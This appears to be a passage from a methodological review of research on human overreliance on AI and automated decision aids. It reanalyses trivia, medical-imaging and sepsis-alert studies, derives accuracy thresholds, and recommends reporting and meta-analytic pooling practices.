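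Participants saw the model's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation, so they could adopt a suggestion and be right even when the model's main answer was wrong. This happened in 22.0% of the responses that adopted a suggestion, so the share of responses that adopted a wrong one was about 48%, not 61%. Xu and colleagues judged whether the model was "wrong" by the most common of 20 separate answers, but the two suggestions came from another prompt that let the model search the web. The adoption percentages fit 231 responses to 77 questions, but the accuracy table lists 228 responses to 76.

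These participants did not answer before seeing the model's suggestions, but another group answered the same questions without them. On the questions the model got wrong, 19.3% of unaided responses were right, compared with 24.6% of responses from people who saw suggestions. The 95% interval for the difference runs from a fall of 2.2 points to a rise of 12.7. There is no sign that the suggestions lowered accuracy on these questions overall, although they may have misled some people and helped others.

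Xu and colleagues nevertheless infer overreliance, because the suggestions raised accuracy significantly on questions the model got right (by 17.4 points) but not on those it got wrong (by 5.3). The lack of a significant gain on the second group doesn't show that the suggestions misled people. A rough calculation from the intervals also suggests that the two gains don't differ significantly from each other.

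The choice of questions also affects the study's other main result, that people with suggestions were right slightly more often than the model (38.3% versus 37.7%). They were right on 60.9% of the questions that the model got right and 24.6% of those it got wrong. At those rates, people beat the model only if its accuracy is below about 39%. If the model had been right on 68.9% of the questions, they would have scored about 50%. Real participants would probably do better on easier questions, but their advantage over the model depends on selecting questions that the model mostly gets wrong.

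Gor and colleagues studied 23 experienced trivia players competing in teams. Each team agreed on an answer, saw suggestions from two AI agents with explanations and confidence scores, and then gave a final answer. Teams switched from a right first answer to a wrong final one in 11 of 666 cases (1.7%). But in most of those 666 cases, the agents gave little or no wrong advice.

| Cases with a right first answer | Harmful switches | Cases | Rate |
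|---|---|---|---|
| All | 11 | 666 | 1.7% |
| The two AIs agreed with each other | 0 | 421 | 0% |
| The two AIs disagreed | 11 | 245 | 4.5% |
| At least one AI agreed with the team | 3 | 604 | 0.5% |
| Neither AI agreed with the team | 8 | 62 | 12.9% |

At least one AI backed the team's right answer in 604 cases, but the AIs disagreed with each other in only 245, so both gave the right answer in at least 359. Those cases can't be used to measure whether people resist wrong advice. The 12.9% is a better guide to what happens when all the advice goes against the team's right answer, though it comes from only 62 cases and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 7% to 23%.

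The published definition and counts also don't match. The appendix defines over-reliance using only cases where at least one AI was wrong, which would exclude those 359. According to the main text, over-reliance exceeded 10% when the AIs agreed on a wrong answer, but the table shows no harmful switches when they agreed. The 666 correct first answers and 998 wrong ones add up to 1,664, more than the 1,440 decisions the experiment should contain.

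Dividing harmful switches by all correct first answers makes the result depend on the aid's accuracy. The person in the earlier 100-trial example had 75 correct first answers with either aid, and made 12 harmful switches with the aid of 0.60 accuracy and three with the aid of 0.90 accuracy. This measure therefore gives 16% and 4%, although the person resisted wrong advice equally well with both aids.

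Even if both rates used the same denominator, the trivia teams might be better at resisting wrong advice. They were experts who could discuss each answer, and they had two advisers whose disagreement could alert them to a mistake. But we can't tell how large any difference is by comparing 61% with 1.7%.

### How pooled analyses treat aid accuracy

*The Benefits of Imperfect Diagnostic Automation* (Wickens and Dixon, 2007), an early synthesis, related people's performance to the reliability of their aids across studies. Zhang and colleagues summarise it as showing that people with an aid may do worse than people without one when the aid's reliability falls below about 70% to 75%. Designers could read this as a minimum standard for an aid's reliability.

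But the threshold should vary with the task and the people. Let *s*₁ be the share of disagreements with right advice in which a person switches, and *s*₀ the share with wrong advice. On a two-option task with independent errors, the aid neither helps nor hurts when its accuracy is:

*hs*₀ / [*hs*₀ + (1 − *h*)*s*₁]

If people switch equally often to right and wrong advice, the threshold is their own unaided accuracy, *h*. For the person who switches to 80% of right advice and 40% of wrong advice, the threshold is 38% when *h* is 0.55, 60% when *h* is 0.75, and 82% when *h* is 0.90. A threshold near 70% may therefore reflect the mix of tasks in the studies more than the aids. The formula also leaves out the time that an aid frees for other work, which can make an inaccurate aid worth having.

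In *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments to compare people working with an AI against the better of the two alone. On average, the combination performed 0.23 standard deviations worse. It tended to do better than either alone when people were more accurate than the AI, and worse than the AI alone when the AI was more accurate.

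Some of that pattern would appear even if people treated every aid the same way. Someone with an *h* of 0.75 and the average switching rates that Berger and colleagues found (34% for right advice and 20% for wrong advice) would be right on about 75% of trials with an aid that is 65% accurate, which is no worse than working alone. With an 85% accurate aid they would be right on 80%, five points below the aid. With a 95% accurate aid they would be right on 82%, almost 13 points below it. The gap widens because the person's accuracy rises more slowly than the aid's.

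People can benefit from advice even when the pooled result is below zero. A negative result means that they did worse than they would have by always accepting the advice, or by always using their own judgement if that was better. To test whether a display helps people use advice, a meta-analysis should compare it with another display at the same error rate.

Sánchez reviews nine main studies of medical AI and doesn't combine the evidence of harm into one estimate, because the studies used different designs and examined different kinds of harm. In one, an eye-tracking experiment with ten breast-screening readers, the AI failed to mark some cancers. The readers found a median of 71% of those cancers without the AI and 39% with it. In another, 44 doctors worked through six cases, and some of the doctors received advice from a language model that contained deliberate errors in three of the cases.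 Averaging these results with those of the BI-RADS experiment would mix missed cancers, wrong ratings and wrong diagnoses, at error rates that the researchers had set for their own purposes.

### Why trends across studies are weak evidence

A *moderator* is a feature of studies that may explain why their effects differ. A meta-analyst can enter the error rate as a moderator and test whether people follow wrong advice more often in studies with more accurate aids, but the result is hard to interpret because error rates were not randomly assigned to the studies.

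Researchers often match the aid's accuracy to that of its users, as in the maze and beer-review experiments, so accurate aids tend to appear in studies of easy tasks. If people overrely less on easy tasks, overreliance will seem to fall as aids become more accurate, whatever effect the error rate itself has.

The trend across studies can be the opposite of the effect within each study. Suppose that in an easy task, people follow 20% of wrong advice from an aid with 0.90 accuracy and 25% from one with 0.95. In a hard task, they follow 50% from an aid with 0.60 accuracy and 55% from one with 0.70. Overreliance rises with accuracy in both tasks. But the rates are much lower in the easy task, where the aids are more accurate, so a line fitted to all four points slopes downwards.

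Selective publication also distorts estimates. With 50 people per group, two error trials each, ρ at 0.3 and rates near 40% and 30%, a result is significant only if the observed difference is at least about 15 points. With twelve error trials, the minimum is about 11 points. If the true effect is 10 points and journals prefer significant results, published studies of accurate aids will exaggerate the effect more because they have fewer error trials. This raises percentage-point estimates for accurate aids, but having fewer error trials also lowers *d*, so the direction of the combined error is hard to predict.

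A single accuracy figure may also poorly describe what people experienced. Pop and colleagues used a simulated X-ray screening task, described by Zhang and colleagues, to compare aids that started at 100%, 60% or 80% reliability and were all 80% reliable afterwards. Participants revised their estimates as the aid changed, and those with high expectations were more sensitive to the changes. A meta-analyst who recorded only the later figure would treat the three conditions as identical. In the BI-RADS experiment, the error rate similarly rose from zero to 30%.

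Overall accuracy can also hide large differences between kinds of advice, so the relevant error rate for a study of alerts is the rate among alerts. Sánchez cites an evaluation of a sepsis-warning model that many US hospitals used. The model detected 33% of sepsis cases and correctly gave no alert in 83% of the other cases, but only 12% of its alerts were right. Those figures imply an overall accuracy of about 80%, yet a nurse responding to an alert was using advice that was wrong 88% of the time, a far higher error rate than in any of the experiments on clinicians above.

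An experiment that randomly assigns people to error rates avoids most of these problems, because the task, the participants and the instructions stay the same. It may still change the mix of errors or the number of error trials, as in the T-and-L experiments, but its designers can control both. A trend across studies is useful mainly for suggesting which error rates to compare in such an experiment.

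### What to report

Most of these problems are easy to correct if authors publish enough detail. The first row of the table matters most, since readers can calculate nearly every measure in it from the counts.

| What to report | What readers can do with it |
|---|---|
| For each group, how often people followed right advice and wrong advice, as counts | Calculate differences, odds ratios and accuracy at another error rate |
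| Unaided accuracy, separately for trials with right and wrong advice | Estimate how many mistakes people would have made alone |
| The number of error trials per person and the standard deviation of scores | Convert *d* to percentage points and estimate ρ |
| The number of different errors, and who saw which | Judge whether the result applies to other mistakes |
| The error rate among the cases shown, by kind of advice and stage of the session | Compare studies on what participants experienced |
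| What participants knew about the aid's accuracy, and any feedback | Separate the effect of experience from that of description |
| Trial-level data, with labels for person and item | Fit one model to several studies |

*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* shows why counts are useful. Nine readers judged 20 brain scans with and without an AI. On scans where the AI marked an aneurysm that wasn't there, inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the AI and 7 of 30 with it. The counts were 18 and 14 for moderately experienced readers, and 19 both times for very experienced readers.

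These counts show that each reader saw ten false alarms in 20 scans, so the aid was wrong on at least half of them. Inexperienced readers failed to rate 11 of the 30 readings as unremarkable even without the AI, and they failed on 12 more when they saw its marks. Someone who didn't know about the first 11 might attribute all 23 to the AI.

### How to pool the results

With trial-level data, researchers can extend the mixed-effects model for error trials to several studies:

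ln[*p*/(1 − *p*)] = baseline + *b*₁ × warning + *b*₂ × error rate + *b*₃ × warning × error rate + study effect + person effect + error effect

Here *p* is again the probability that a person follows a piece of wrong advice. *b*₂ describes how *p* varies with the error rate, and *b*₃ describes whether the warning's effect varies with the error rate. A second model of the same form covers trials with right advice. The warning's effect should also be allowed to vary between studies, because the same warning may work better in one task than in another.

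If some studies varied the error rate and others didn't, the model should include each study's average error rate and each group's difference from that average as separate terms. The second term uses only comparisons within studies, so its coefficient is the more trustworthy estimate of the error rate's effect. When the two coefficients differ, the studies probably differ in something else, such as task difficulty.

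Many papers report only totals. A meta-analyst can still use them, but must not count every response as independent evidence. Dividing the number of responses by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of responses per person and ρ is the correlation between responses from the same person, gives the equivalent number of independent responses. For 100 people with six error trials each and a ρ of 0.3, that number is 240, not 600. In the aneurysm study, the 30 readings from inexperienced readers came from three people, so with the same ρ they are equivalent to about eight independent readings. A meta-analysis that treated them as 30 would give the study too much weight.

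When counts are small, many groups will have no harmful switches, and the odds ratio is then zero or impossible to calculate. Some researchers add 0.5 to each count, which can noticeably change the result when each group has only a few errors. A model fitted directly to the counts doesn't need this adjustment.

After pooling the rates for right and wrong advice, researchers can calculate how the warning would change accuracy at a particular system's error rate. In the earlier example, a hospital with a 0.90 aid would expect the warning to lower accuracy by 1.2 points, even if most of the studies had found a gain. The calculation is most reliable within the range of error rates the studies covered, because people may check a more accurate aid less carefully.
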